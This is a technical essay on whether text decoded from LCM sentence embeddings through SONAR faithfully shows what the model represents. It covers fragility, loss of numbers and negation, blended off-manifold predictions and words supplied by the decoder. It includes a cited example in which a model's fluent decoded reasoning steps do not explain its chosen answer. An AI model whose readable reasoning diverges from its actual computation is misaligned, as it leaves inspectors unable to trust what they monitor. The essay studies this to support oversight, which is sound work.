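A sentence can survive auto-encoding and still be easy to damage. Barrault and colleagues call an embedding fragile if a small change to the vector greatly changes the meaning of the decoded text. Their measure starts with a text w and its vector x = E(w). It mixes x with random noise, decodes the result, and compares the new text with w:

x′ = denormalize(√(1 − α) × normalize(x) + √α × ε)

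fragility(w) = −average of score(w, D(x′))

ε is a vector of 1,024 random draws from a normal distribution, and α sets the amount of noise, from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). Normalizing subtracts each position's median over many sentences and divides by the spread of the middle half of its values, which puts the 1,024 numbers on a common scale. Denormalizing reverses this. The score is higher when the two texts are more alike, and the average is over many values of α and ε. Because of the minus sign, a fragility closer to zero means a more fragile text.

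At α = 0.2, the formula multiplies each normalized number by √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and adds √0.2 ≈ 0.45 times a random draw. If one position held 0.6 and the draw was −1.0, the new value would be 0.89 × 0.6 − 0.45 ≈ 0.09. That number changes a lot, but the vector as a whole changes less. In 1,024 dimensions, random noise is almost always nearly at right angles to the original vector, so if the two have about the same length, the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy vectors is close to 0.89.

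Suppose the decodings of an ordinary sentence score 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as α rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The mean is 0.44, so the sentence's fragility is −0.44. A web address that scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 at the first three levels and 0 at the other six has a fragility of −0.12. Both texts might be decoded perfectly without noise, but the web address's scores drop at lower noise levels.

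Barrault and colleagues ran this procedure on 50 million random pieces of text at those nine noise levels. They scored the results with BLEU and with the cosine similarity between the original and decoded texts in mGTE, an encoder unrelated to SONAR. Fragility varied widely from one text to another. As noise increased, both scores fell markedly more slowly for the noise-trained decoder than for the existing one. Fragility therefore depends on the encoder and decoder together, and an inspector who changes decoders also changes which texts are fragile.

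Longer texts were more fragile on average. Without noise, BLEU was only 1–2% lower for long sentences than for short ones, but with noise both scores dropped much faster as length increased. The team warns that sentences above 250 characters can be extremely challenging for SONAR and for an LCM. But cutting a long sentence in the wrong place can leave short pieces that are more fragile than the whole, and short technical phrases can be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length.

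BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity as the noise increased. This may mean that noise changes the wording before the meaning, since cosine similarity gives more credit for paraphrases. But a sentence encoder may also give high similarity to two texts that differ in one crucial detail. Janeiro and colleagues ran the hard matching test on three general-purpose encoders in 80 languages, and their error rates were 22%, 44% and 60%, compared with 9.9% for SONAR. In each error, the encoder placed a sentence closer to a decoy, such as an altered copy of a translation, than to the correct translation. The mGTE encoder was not one of the three, and the test compares sentences across languages, which general-purpose encoders are not mainly built for. Still, the result is a reason not to treat high cosine similarity as proof that a number or a negation has survived.

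Barrault and colleagues found that the most fragile 5% of texts were mainly web links, references, unique identifiers, numerical entries and text that mixes languages. They suggest that SONAR's training data included little of this material, or that its tokenizer splits it badly. Yet they report that SONAR auto-encodes links, references, numbers and code "surprisingly well" when the vector is exact. The encoder does record the content of these texts, but it gives different texts such similar vectors that a small error can change what is decoded.

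One likely reason is that SONAR was trained without a contrastive loss, a term that rewards the encoder for keeping different sentences far apart. Janeiro and colleagues describe the space as relatively "collapsed" because of this. The distance loss pulls translations together, and only training the decoder to produce the right words keeps "The river rose two metres" separate from "The river rose three metres". If the vectors for two figures lie close together, the decoder can tell them apart on exact input but confuse them after a slight shift. A slight shift from "cautioned" usually produces another verb of warning, which keeps most of the meaning, but changing any digit in an identifier makes it wrong.

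The averages from the 50-million-text study are better for ranking texts than for predicting errors. They count α = 0.1 and α = 0.9 equally, although at α = 0.9 the noise has three times the weight of the original vector and hardly any sentence could survive. An average over all noise levels does not show what happens at the level that matches a model's actual errors, which is what an inspector needs to know.

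Barrault and colleagues warn that LCMs will have difficulty accurately predicting sentences with fragile content, and that the factual accuracy of these sentences "may easily be compromised". They also trained a Two-Tower model in which fragile sentences counted for less. This model was slightly better at distinguishing the real next sentence from other sentences. On web text, the real next sentence was closer to the model's prediction than 76.5% of other sentences were, up from 75.4% with equal weights. On Wikipedia, the share rose from 78.8% to 80.7%. But the model's predictions were also slightly farther from the real next sentence on average, and the team kept equal weights for its later models.

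### Rounding the vectors

Quantized SONAR space gives another view of where a sentence's exact wording is stored. Each vector in it is a sum of 64 codebook entries. Choosing one of the 8,192 (2¹³) entries in a codebook takes 13 bits, so the whole sentence takes 64 × 13 = 832 bits. Storing the 1,024 numbers of an unquantized vector at 16 bits each takes 16,384 bits, about twenty times as many.

Barrault and colleagues learned the codebooks from 15 million English sentences, then used them to encode and decode Flores sentences. With all 64 codebooks, BLEU reached about 70% of its value for unrounded vectors, or about 56 if the unrounded score was near 80, as in their other English test. BLEU rose steadily as they added codebooks, so even the later ones, which make ever smaller corrections, help recover words. Some of the wording therefore depends on fine detail in the vector, as the fragility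 results also indicate.

Training a decoder on quantized vectors recovered some of the loss. The team used 1.2 million English sentences and, for some of them, left out up to a third of the codebooks so that the decoder would learn to handle rougher approximations. As in the earlier comparisons, a decoder suited to its input reproduced more of the original words from the same vectors. The team attributes part of the remaining difficulty to SONAR, which wasn't designed to be easy to quantize. A space designed for quantization might lose less.

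These losses apply directly to the two quantized LCMs, because every vector they output is a sum of codebook entries. Even a quantized model that chose the best available entry at each step often could not express a sentence exactly. The Two-Tower model isn't restricted to codebook entries, so for it the result measures how much exact wording is lost when a vector is only approximately right.

### Names, numbers and negation

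The hard matching test measures the facts an inspector cares about more directly than BLEU does. Janeiro and colleagues list the changes in its altered sentences: added or removed negation, opposites, different modal verbs such as "will" for "may", different people or places, and different quantities or dates. SONAR's error rate was 15.2% on this test and 1.4% on an easier version without the altered sentences. Almost all of the errors on the harder test therefore involve a sentence whose vector was closer to an altered version than to its true translation.

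Like the auto-encoding average, this figure covers many languages with little data. The error rate was 4.8% for French, 6.5% for Russian, 7.1% for Swahili and 7.9% for Spanish. In these languages, SONAR usually distinguishes a correct statement from one with the wrong name, number or polarity, but it fails often enough to matter to someone who reads hundreds of decoded sentences.

The test is limited as evidence about decoding because it compares a foreign sentence with English ones and never uses the decoder. An error shows that the vectors are badly arranged, but not what text would result. The two English sentences still have different vectors, so the decoder might reproduce both correctly. The published rates also combine all the kinds of alteration, so they cannot show whether SONAR handles numbers worse than negation. The fragility study suggests that numbers are a particular problem,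 but it does not single out negation, which is usually expressed with very common words such as "not".

The new version of SONAR shows that better training can reduce these errors. Janeiro and colleagues had a language model write altered copies of training sentences and trained the encoder to separate them from the originals. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", the copies included "It was not carrying a special mission unit" and a version with 12 units. The new encoder had an error rate of 6.1% on the hard matching test in about 200 languages, compared with 15.3% for the original SONAR.

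Smaller trial runs show which parts of the training helped. An encoder that learned only to bring translations together and push other sentences apart had an error rate of 16.2%. Adding a decoder that had to write the translation from the vector cut this to 9.0%, and adding the altered sentences cut it to 7.1%. The decoder has to produce every word, which evidently forces the encoder to keep details it could otherwise drop. The original SONAR was also trained with a decoder, which may be why it does much better on this test than encoders trained without one.

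The new vectors also allow almost perfect reconstruction, at least of whole documents. Janeiro and colleagues encoded each sentence of a document separately into 1,024 numbers, then trained a model to reproduce the full text from the sequence of vectors. On 100 documents averaging 6,725 characters, the model scored 99.71 BLEU and got 99.9% of individual words right, or roughly one wrong word per document. The documents surely contained names and figures, so the new vectors must preserve most of those too.

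That result does not carry over to the LCM of 2024, which uses the original SONAR. The model that rebuilt the documents also differed from an LCM's sentence decoder because it received the vectors of all the sentences at once, so it might recover a name that was unclear in one vector from another. An inspector who decodes one vector at a time cannot do this. Still, the experiment shows that an embedding space can align languages and retain nearly all the wording, so the large loss of wording caused by the original SONAR's recipe was avoidable.

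The evidence that the original SONAR preserves a sentence's content is strongest for its topic and main claim. Duquenne and colleagues compared translations made through a single SONAR vector with those of NLLB 1B, which has access to every token. Across 89 languages, SONAR scored 85.9 for translation into English on COMET, a measure trained to agree with human ratings, and NLLB scored 86.5. From English, the scores were 84.2 and 85.2. People rate a translation lower when it gets wrong who did what to whom, so SONAR could not have scored this close to NLLB if its vectors regularly lost that information.

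Well-known names in ordinary prose probably survive in most cases, as they did in the diabetes sentence, although that is one example chosen by SONAR's makers. Rare names are less certain to survive because the decoder was trained on fewer examples of them. Figures, dates and negation can be decoded correctly from an exact vector, but the matching errors and the fragility results are reasons to check them. The decoded sentence "The river rose two metres overnight" is better evidence that the vector concerns a rising river than that it specifies two metres.

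Code and identifiers are the least reliably preserved. SONAR was trained on translated prose, and when Janeiro and colleagues tested how well encoders could find the same piece of code in another programming language, SONAR had the highest error rate of the models compared, at 26.9%. The new version, which was also trained on code, had an error rate of 16.6%. Readers can often spot a garbled sentence, but errors in code and identifiers are harder to notice because, for example, a serial number with one wrong digit looks like any other.

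A more direct test than BLEU would encode and decode pairs of sentences that differ in one fact, such as "two metres" and "three metres" or "closed" and "did not close", and count how often each fact is preserved. It would use the exact vectors first, then add a little noise. Errors on the exact vectors would count against premise 1. Errors that appear only with noise would mean that SONAR vectors encode the fact, but that the decoded text reports it reliably only when the vector is almost exactly right.

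## Predicted embeddings that correspond to no sentence

An LCM predicts an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and nothing in its design forces them to match the encoding of any text. Tests of encoding and decoding don't cover this case because they start from real sentences. The second premise of the argument for trusting decoded text is that predicted embeddings are close enough to those of real sentences for SONAR to decode them correctly.

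### Sentences as separate points

SONAR's encoder gives every text one vector. There are only finitely many texts below a given length, so their embeddings form a finite set of points in a continuous space. This is why Barrault and colleagues picture sentences as a cloud of points. A predicted vector will almost never match one of these points exactly.

Premise 2 therefore cannot require an exact match. A prediction slightly away from the encoding of "The council closed the bridge to traffic" should still decode to that sentence. The problem is predictions that are off-manifold, meaning away from the region that genuine embeddings occupy. Barrault and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that small modelling errors could produce vectors that do not decode into a correct sentence. *Cosmos* (2025), which describes another diffusion-based text generator, likewise notes that broad regions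 of that system's space contain vectors that correspond to no text.

Models that work with single words can correct a predicted vector that matches no word by replacing it with the vector of the nearest word. Zhang (2026), in *When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough*, describes how an earlier system, Diffusion-LM, does this with each estimated vector before it continues. An LCM cannot do the same with sentences because, unlike the words in a vocabulary, there are too many possible sentences to search.

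### Why squared error leads to an average

The Base-LCM learns by minimising the squared distance between its prediction and the vector of the real next sentence. Suppose the text about the cracked bridge has two equally likely next sentences, and SONAR space has only two dimensions. The sentence saying that the council closed the bridge has the vector a = (1, 0), and the sentence saying that the engineers ordered repairs has the vector b = (0, 1).

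If the model outputs a, its squared error is 0 half the time and (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2 the other half, so its expected error is 1.0. Outputting b, or picking one of the two at random, also gives 1.0. The midpoint (0.5, 0.5) matches neither embedding, but its error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 whichever sentence follows. Training on squared error therefore favours the midpoint.

The same holds for any number of continuations. Let X be the vector of the next sentence, and let μ be the average of all possible values of X, weighted by their probabilities. For any prediction p,

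E‖p − X‖² = ‖p − μ‖² + E‖X − μ‖²

where E stands for the expected value. (Expanding the square also produces a cross term, but it is zero because X − μ averages to zero.) The model can change only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p = μ. A larger network or more data would bring the Base-LCM closer to this average, and not necessarily any closer to a sentence.

This matters less when the text is more predictable. If a has a probability of 0.9 and b has a probability of 0.1, the average is (0.9, 0.1), which is only 0.14 from a. If ten continuations are equally likely, and their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the average is 0.95 from each.

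A model that instead samples a continuation with the correct probabilities has an expected squared error of 2E‖X − μ‖², twice the error of predicting the average, as in the two-sentence example. A model that always outputs a real sentence can therefore score worse on this measure than one that never does.

The diffusion models are also trained with squared error, but they take a noisy vector as input along with the context. Their best estimate is the average embedding of the sentences compatible with both. At the start of generation the vector is pure noise and excludes no sentences, so the estimate is the same average that the Base-LCM is trained to predict. Text decoded from these early estimates would reflect a blend of sentences. As the noise falls, fewer sentences remain compatible, and the estimate can move close to one of them.

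Sentences whose vectors lie very close together are harder to separate in this way. If the noisy vector fits a four times as well as b, the estimate is (0.8, 0.2), and the process has to remove the remaining mixture before it ends. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) found that diffusion models frequently generate samples between nearby clusters of their training data, where no real data lie. This happened less often when there were more training samples and when the clusters were farther apart. The experiments used images and toy data, so the effect in an LCM is unknown. But SONAR can place sentences that differ only in a number close together, so an LCM might blend them.

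Guidance can also push a diffusion LCM's prediction outside the cloud of genuine embeddings. If c is the estimate made with the context and u is the estimate made without it, the default setting gives u + 3(c − u). When u is the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) and c is a, the result is (2, −1), which is well past a in the direction away from b. Barrault and colleagues rescale the result to limit this overshoot, and the network makes a fresh estimate at each of the 40 steps, which can correct some of it. But no step checks that the final vector lies near a genuine embedding.

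### What blended vectors decode to

Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, published several examples of what SONAR's decoder outputs for a blend of two sentence embeddings. They encoded "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library", then decoded points along the line between the two vectors. The decoder output the first sentence a quarter of the way along, "I like to walk in the park" at the midpoint, and the second sentence three quarters of the way along.

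That sentence is fluent and plausible, but it matches neither original. It combines the activity from one with the place from the other. In a second example, one review described a restaurant's food as terrible and its service as slow, and the other described the food as excellent and the service as prompt. The midpoint decoded to "The food in this restaurant is excellent and the service is slow."

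Kersting and colleagues, who use SONAR to check whether text agrees with a reference collection, take these results as a sign that the space is well organized, since points between two sentences have meanings between theirs. The same results are a problem for someone inspecting an LCM. If a very good review and a very bad one are both likely under the model but a mixed one is not, the model might still output this midpoint. The decoded text would then be a mixed review, and a reader could not tell from it that such a review was unlikely under the model.

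Longer sentences can break down more visibly. Kersting and colleagues took two long sentences, one about a well-planned journey that succeeded and one about a badly planned journey that failed. They started at the midpoint between the two embeddings and moved half the distance between them in a random direction. A reader would notice that something was wrong with the decoded text, which described a "pernicious intercontinental journey" whose preparation "was not aware of any substantial obstacle arrangements".

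Similar experiments in other embedding spaces suggest that plausible-looking blends are common. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) reports that midpoints often decode into recognizable, locally coherent text. This text is usually not a meaningful average of the two originals but tends to recombine their phrases, much as SONAR did with the park and the library. *Cosmos* measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model, at points between two encoded texts. Perplexity rose away from the endpoints, but much more slowly in a space trained to be smooth. Smoothing helps generation, but it may remove the awkward wording that would alert a reader to a blend.

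These blends are artificial, since the researchers constructed them from two known sentences. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) decoded predicted SONAR vectors. They recorded the internal activity of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, at the break before a new paragraph, then trained a linear map from that activity to the SONAR vector of the coming paragraph and decoded the map's outputs. The decoded text was at least in a general domain related to Llama's paragraph in 76% of cases, but it shared details with some supporting facts in only 3%.

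Errors in SONAR's own encoding and decoding explain little of this. When Pochinkov and colleagues encoded and decoded the paragraphs directly, the decoded text had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the originals under a separate embedding model, compared with 0.55 for text decoded from the mapped vectors. A second method, which put the same activity back into Llama and let it continue writing, recovered supported details in 15% of cases, so Llama's activity held more detail than the mapped vectors conveyed. A linear map is much cruder than an LCM, so these percentages do not carry over to LCMs. But averaging would produce the same pattern, because likely paragraphs tend to share a subject and differ in their details.

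### Two distances from the real next sentence

Barrault and colleagues recognized that an LCM might predict vectors unlike any real embedding, and they designed a measure to detect it. They gave each model the real preceding sentences and compared its prediction v with the vector x of the real next sentence in two ways:

distance before the round trip = ‖v − x‖

distance after the round trip = ‖E(D(v)) − x‖

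They reasoned that decoding might pull abnormal vectors back towards plausible ones, so the more abnormal the predictions, the more the second distance would exceed the first. The table gives the averages for ROC-stories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life, and for C4, a collection of web pages.

| Model | Stories, before | Stories, after | Web pages, before | Web pages, after |
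|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.177 | 0.237 | 0.204 | 0.261 |
| One-Tower | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.279 | 0.273 |
| Two-Tower | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Quantized, vector target | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 | 0.283 |
| Quantized, codebook target | 0.240 | 0.246 | 0.270 | 0.282 |

Before the round trip, the Base-LCM's predictions are closest to the real sentence, as expected from a model trained to minimize that distance. The derivation above also gives the rough size of this lead. Random draws from the true distribution of next sentences would have twice the squared error of the average, or about 1.41 times the distance. On the stories, One-Tower's distance is 1.33 times the Base-LCM's.

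The Base-LCM's lead disappears after the round trip. Its average distance on the stories grows by 0.060, to about the same level as the other models', and by similar amounts on web pages, Wikipedia and books. Barrault and colleagues suggest that averaging is the cause. A prediction that lies between the possible sentences loses its advantage when it is decoded into particular words.

The diffusion models show almost no change, which makes it tempting to conclude that their predictions already lie near genuine sentences. That conclusion does not follow, because neither distance is the round-trip displacement ‖r‖. By the triangle inequality,

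‖r‖ ≥ | ‖E(D(v)) − x‖ − ‖v − x‖ |

so the gap between the two distances sets only a lower limit on the displacement. For the Base-LCM on the stories, the average displacement is at least 0.060. For One-Tower the limit is zero, which says nothing.

The vectors a and b from the earlier example show why. Let the real next sentence be at (0, 0), the prediction at (1, 0) and its round trip at (0, 1). Both are at distance 1 from the real sentence, but the round trip has moved the vector by 1.41. For One-Tower, the average displacement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.472. If the prediction and its round trip typically lay in unrelated directions from the real sentence, the average displacement would be about 0.33, which is larger than the distance from either one to the real sentence.

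Diffusion does not guarantee a small displacement. Barrault and colleagues trained several versions of the Two-Tower model that differed in how much training time they spent at each noise level. One version used a wide sigmoid schedule, which spread training evenly across a broad range of levels. On web pages, its predictions were on average 0.307 from the real next sentence, and after the round trip they were 0.265 from it. The round trip must have moved them by at least 0.042 on average, which is not far below the Base-LCM's lower limit of 0.057 on the same text. On Wikipedia, the lower limit for this version was 0.044.

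Here the round trip brought the vectors closer to the real sentence, the opposite of the Base-LCM's result. The decoder may have ignored leftover noise or overshoot in the predictions, so that encoding the text again produced a cleaner vector. A measure that counts only increases in distance after decoding would miss this effect. The variant was also the best of the group at distinguishing the real next sentence from other sentences, so a model can predict well even when its vectors are displaced.

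A displacement of this size could change details in the decoded sentence. Kersting and colleagues added random noise with a length of about 0.03 to the vector of a long regulatory sentence, ten times. The sentence estimated a cost of 29 million dollars, with a range from 7.7 to 87 million. All ten decodings kept the 29 million, but none kept the range. Some gave 77 to 87 million, others 7.7 to 8.7 million, and one gave 7,700 to 8,700 dollars. Kersting and colleagues do not report the decoding without noise, so SONAR may have got the range wrong anyway. But the range varied among the ten decodings, so even shifts of 0.03 can change which figures the decoder writes. The average displacements of the Base-LCM and the wide-sigmoid model are larger than 0.03.

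### Measuring the displacement directly

The direct test is to take each vector v that an LCM predicts, decode it, encode the resulting text and record the distance ‖v − E(D(v))‖. The test does not need the real next sentence, so it would also work on text that the model generates freely. Barrault and colleagues computed both vectors but did not report the distance between them, and no one else appears to have published it for an LCM. Running the test would take little effort because Meta has released SONAR's encoder and decoder and the LCM training code.

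A small displacement would be good evidence for premise 2. E(D(v)) is a genuine embedding, so the displacement is at least the distance from v to the nearest genuine embedding. If the displacement is only 0.02, some real sentence has an embedding within 0.02 of v.

A large displacement would be harder to interpret, because the vector might be far from every sentence or close to one that the decoder failed to write. Even genuine embeddings move in a round trip when SONAR rewords the sentence. The Base-LCM's gap of 0.060 therefore shows that its vectors moved but doesn't prove that they started far from every sentence, though the averaging argument makes that the likely explanation.

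Interpreting the displacement therefore requires three comparisons. Measuring it for real sentences of similar length would show how much movement is normal, and measuring it for midpoints between unrelated sentences would show what a known blend looks like. The third comparison is with the distance between sentences that differ in one important fact. Kersting and colleagues changed "may be available" to "may not be available" in a long sentence about funding, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.98. Adding the harmless words "very well" to the original instead gave a similarity of 0.96. A displacement that is small compared with the distance between unrelated sentences could still be large enough to reverse a claim.

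The averages should also be broken down by how many continuations the context allows. If blending is the cause, displacement should be smallest where the next sentence is almost fixed and largest where many continuations are possible. Repeating the test with different starting noise would also help, because a diffusion model that converges on one sentence in each run should produce distinct clusters of vectors with few between them.

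Closeness to a real embedding would not guarantee that a vector decodes correctly. Zhang studied a system that generates one vector per word from BERT, an older language model, and decodes all the words at once. Some generated vectors had a cosine similarity near 1 to the real ones but still decoded into repetitive or uncertain text. SONAR's decoder writes one token at a time, based partly on the tokens before it, so the same error might instead produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

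### Indirect evidence from the quality of the output

Without a direct measurement, the best evidence comes from how well the predictions and their decoded sentences fit the context. Barrault and colleagues report two such measures. Contrastive accuracy is the share of other sentences in a batch whose vectors are farther from the prediction than the real next sentence is. Mutual information is the extent to which the context makes the decoded sentence more predictable:

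mutual information = [log p(sentence | previous ten sentences) − log p(sentence)] ÷ number of tokens

The probabilities come from GPT-2, a small language model. A score near zero means the decoded sentence has little to do with what came before.

On the stories, contrastive accuracy was 72.4% for the Base-LCM, 80.2% for One-Tower and 80.6% for Two-Tower. Mutual information differed much more, from 0.062 for the Base-LCM to 0.977 for One-Tower and 1.137 for Two-Tower, with the quantized models at 0.610 and 0.682. On web pages, the Base-LCM's mutual information was −0.105, which means its sentences were less likely after the real context than with no context. This could happen if the model predicts an average embedding that decodes into a sentence no one would write at that point.

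These figures are good evidence that diffusion avoids the worst of the Base-LCM's averaging, but weaker evidence that its vectors lie near real sentences. Contrastive accuracy compares a prediction's distance from the real next sentence with its distance from others, so a prediction can score well while being far from all of them. Mutual information depends only on the decoded text, so a decoder that turned a poor vector into a suitable sentence would raise the score. Repetition also raises it. The diffusion models paraphrased the preceding text more than the other models did, and Barrault and colleagues note that more paraphrasing went with higher mutual information.

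The 7-billion-parameter model's fluency gives another indication. Barrault and colleagues used a classifier that estimates the probability that a sentence is linguistically acceptable, and averaged its scores over each model's output:

| Task | LCM (7B) | Llama-3.1-8B | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.767 | 0.973 | 0.850 |
| Summarizing news in one sentence (XSum) | 0.683 | 0.941 | 0.987 |
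| Summarizing long documents to 10% of their length | 0.791 | 0.907 | not reported |
| Expanding CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.474 | 0.844 | not reported |
| Expanding XSum summaries | 0.603 | 0.898 | not reported |

The LCM scored lowest when it had to expand a summary into a longer text. Expanding leaves more freedom in choosing the next sentence than summarizing does, so blended predictions should be more common. SONAR's decoder normally writes well-formed sentences, so low fluency suggests that it received unusual vectors.

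The LCM's lower fluency scores have other possible explanations. Barrault and colleagues point out that classifiers of this kind may favour the style of token models. Human-written summaries did score lower than Llama's on CNN and Daily Mail news, although they scored higher on XSum. SONAR's rewording may also reduce fluency, even for genuine embeddings. Scoring the human-written summaries after encoding and decoding them would show how much the rewording lowers the score. Any further shortfall in the LCM's output would have to come from its predictions.

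### Training the model through the decoder

If poor vectors are the problem, one remedy is to train the model on what its vectors decode to. *SONAR-LLM* does this by passing the error back through the frozen SONAR decoder. The decoder receives the predicted vector v and the real sentence's tokens up to some position, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is

loss = −Σ log p(real token | v, earlier real tokens)

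summed over the sentence. A vector that decodes to "I like to walk in the park" now has a high loss if the real sentence was about either running in the park or walking in the library.

The team trained SONAR-LLM, the two kinds of LCM and a token model on simple children's stories, with three runs at each size. They gave each model the first two sentences of 512 stories and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade the continuations. At the largest size, nominally 900 million parameters, the average scores were:

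| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Diffusion LCM (Two-Tower) | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Squared-error LCM | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The grammar scores are the most useful for testing premise 2. SONAR-LLM's score of 7.1 shows that the frozen SONAR decoder can write fairly grammatical stories when it receives suitable vectors. The two LCMs' low scores therefore suggest that the problem lies in the vectors they predicted. For models of this size, this is stronger evidence against premise 2 than the 7-billion-parameter model's fluency scores, because the comparison includes another model that works in the same embedding space.

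The diffusion LCM did much worse here than in Barrault and colleagues' story test, where Two-Tower nearly matched a token model for coherence. Their models were larger and trained on different data. They also measured coherence with a classifier trained to tell natural documents from ones with shuffled sentences, so sentences with poor grammar could still score well if their order was sensible. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain in a larger diffusion LCM.

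Other tests gave the same ranking. When the models wrote the third sentence of a story, SONAR-LLM and the token model both scored 39.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequences shared with the real sentence. The diffusion LCM scored 31.2 and the squared-error LCM 26.1. On one-sentence news summaries, a larger SONAR-LLM scored 18.5 and a larger diffusion LCM 12.0. Janeiro and colleagues' Spectrum model also learns by predicting tokens, and they trained it to predict sentence vectors only to warm up one part of it.

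Numbers remained difficult. A 1.3-billion-parameter SONAR-LLM, fine-tuned to find a number in a long text and repeat it exactly, succeeded in 21.6% of cases. Training the decoder as well raised the rate to 41%, but made no significant difference on summaries. A model can thus learn to predict vectors that decode into good ordinary prose and still get most of the figures it has to reproduce wrong.

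Unfreezing the decoder makes the model harder to inspect. If the two train together, the model can begin to use vectors in ways that only its own decoder can interpret, and re-encoding the text with the original SONAR encoder becomes a less reliable check. Freezing the decoder prevents this. The gain on numbers may come from better vectors, better decoding or the model and decoder adapting to each other, and the accuracy figures cannot separate these.

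### Whether decodability secures faithfulness

Training through the decoder makes decoded text more likely to be grammatical and to fit the context. A faithful readout must also include the information that the model's later steps use from the vector, and the training does not require this.

One reason is that the loss can favour a vector that holds several sentences. Suppose again that the council closing the bridge and the engineers ordering repairs are equally likely. If v makes the decoder assign the first sentence a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01, the expected loss is ½(0.01 + 4.61) = 2.31. If the decoder assigns each 0.5, the loss is 0.69, the lowest possible. It can do this by splitting its probability between "council" and "engineers" and then completing whichever sentence it has begun. Unlike the midpoint under squared error, such a vector need not decode into a muddled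 sentence, but the reader sees only one of the two sentences, with no sign that the other was just as likely.

The loss also does not require v to lie near a genuine embedding, because it depends only on the decoder's output, and many different vectors can produce the same output. During training, SONAR-LLM's context consists of the encodings of real sentences, so training never rewards the model for using its own predictions as their decoded text would suggest. If such a vector goes straight back into the model, later steps can use anything it contains, including information that does not affect the decoded text.

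Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this point in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, which distinguishes continuous from discretized inference. They also train a model through a frozen decoder, but they use GPT-2 and their own embeddings instead of SONAR. Their reason for training through the decoder is that squared error would average different continuations together, while this method should keep predictions in the region the decoder can read.

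Hwang and colleagues also compared two kinds of embedding. Both came from training an encoder to help a decoder write the next reasoning step, but one kind was trained with an extra term that pulled each vector towards the encoding of that step. With continuous inference, the extra term lowered accuracy on a logic puzzle from 92.6% to 81.6% but raised accuracy on a planning task from 70.5% to 80.8%. They suggest that solving the puzzle benefits from keeping track of several possibilities at once, which is harder when each vector is tied to one sentence. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, a model can reason better on some problems with vectors that no single sentence describes, and keeping its predictions close to genuine embeddings would make it worse at those problems.

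The decoded steps were readable but did not always support the answer. GPT-4o rated them lower than ordinary written reasoning, and soundness was their largest weakness. In one example, the question asks why a hungry person would go fishing. The model's decoded steps say that fishing appeals to people who enjoy the outdoors and people do it for fun, which points towards the option "have fun", but the model chooses the correct answer, "catching fish". Although the model was trained to produce decodable vectors, its fluent steps do not explain its choice. One example cannot show how often this happens.

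Another remedy is to restrict the possible predictions, but they can still be averages. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* uses probability-weighted mixtures of codebook entries, which rules out arbitrary vectors, but training still minimises the squared distance from the real next vector. If a and b were two equally likely entries, the mixture would again be (0.5, 0.5).

*Cola2* (2026) instead allows predicted vectors to be imperfect. Its model proposes vectors for a block of text, decodes them into words and encodes those words again. Only the new encoding enters the history used to generate later blocks, so an off-manifold prediction can affect those blocks only through the text it produced.

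## Words supplied by the decoder rather than the embedding

When an LCM predicts an imperfect vector, SONAR's decoder still turns it into a sentence. Because the decoder is itself a language model, it can produce likely words that depend little on the vector. This casts doubt on the third premise of the argument for trusting decoded text, which is that the words of the sentence come from the vector.

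Duquenne and colleagues cautioned that the decoder's language modelling may restore information missing from genuine embeddings. A predicted embedding can have less definite content, which leaves more for the decoder to fill in.

### How a vague vector becomes a specific sentence

The decoder computes a probability for each possible next token from the vector v and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole sentence s, made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, is therefore

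p(s | v) = p(w₁ | v) × p(w₂ | v, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | v, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

After the first token, a word can be likely because of the vector, because of the earlier words or because of both. A ratio separates the two:

contribution of v = log₂ [p(word | v, earlier words) ÷ p(word | earlier words)]

The denominator is the decoder prior, which can be estimated by averaging the word's probability over the vectors of many other sentences that begin with the same words. The result is in bits, and one bit means that the vector doubles the word's probability.

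Suppose a vector represents a river rising but holds nothing about how far. The decoder writes "The river rose two metres", with these invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability with this vector | Probability from earlier words alone | Contribution of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.90 | 0.01 | 6.5 bits |
| rose | 0.80 | 0.05 | 4.0 bits |
| two | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 bits |
| metres | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 bits |

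The vector determines the subject and the event but has no effect on the number. The decoder writes "two" because that is the most likely number. If it always picks the most probable word, it will write "two" on every run, so consistent text does not show that the number came from the vector. A high probability is weak evidence too, because a likely word such as "metres" can be just as likely with another vector.

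The depth of SONAR's 24-layer decoder may add to the problem. A deep decoder maps different vectors to the same sentence more easily than a shallow one does. This lets it produce good sentences from a wider range of vectors, but it also makes it harder to tell from the output which vector the decoder received.

Barrault and colleagues, who developed the LCM, also attribute some of its wording to the decoder. When the 7-billion-parameter model expanded news summaries into articles, its text shared fewer word sequences with the original articles than Llama's did (a ROUGE-L score of 30.9 against 37.8). They say they expected this because a decoder trained for translation tends to paraphrase. An inspector should therefore not read much into the choice between "warned" and "cautioned". The decoder also chooses names and numbers by the same process, and those matter more.

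### The dilemma of a noise-trained decoder

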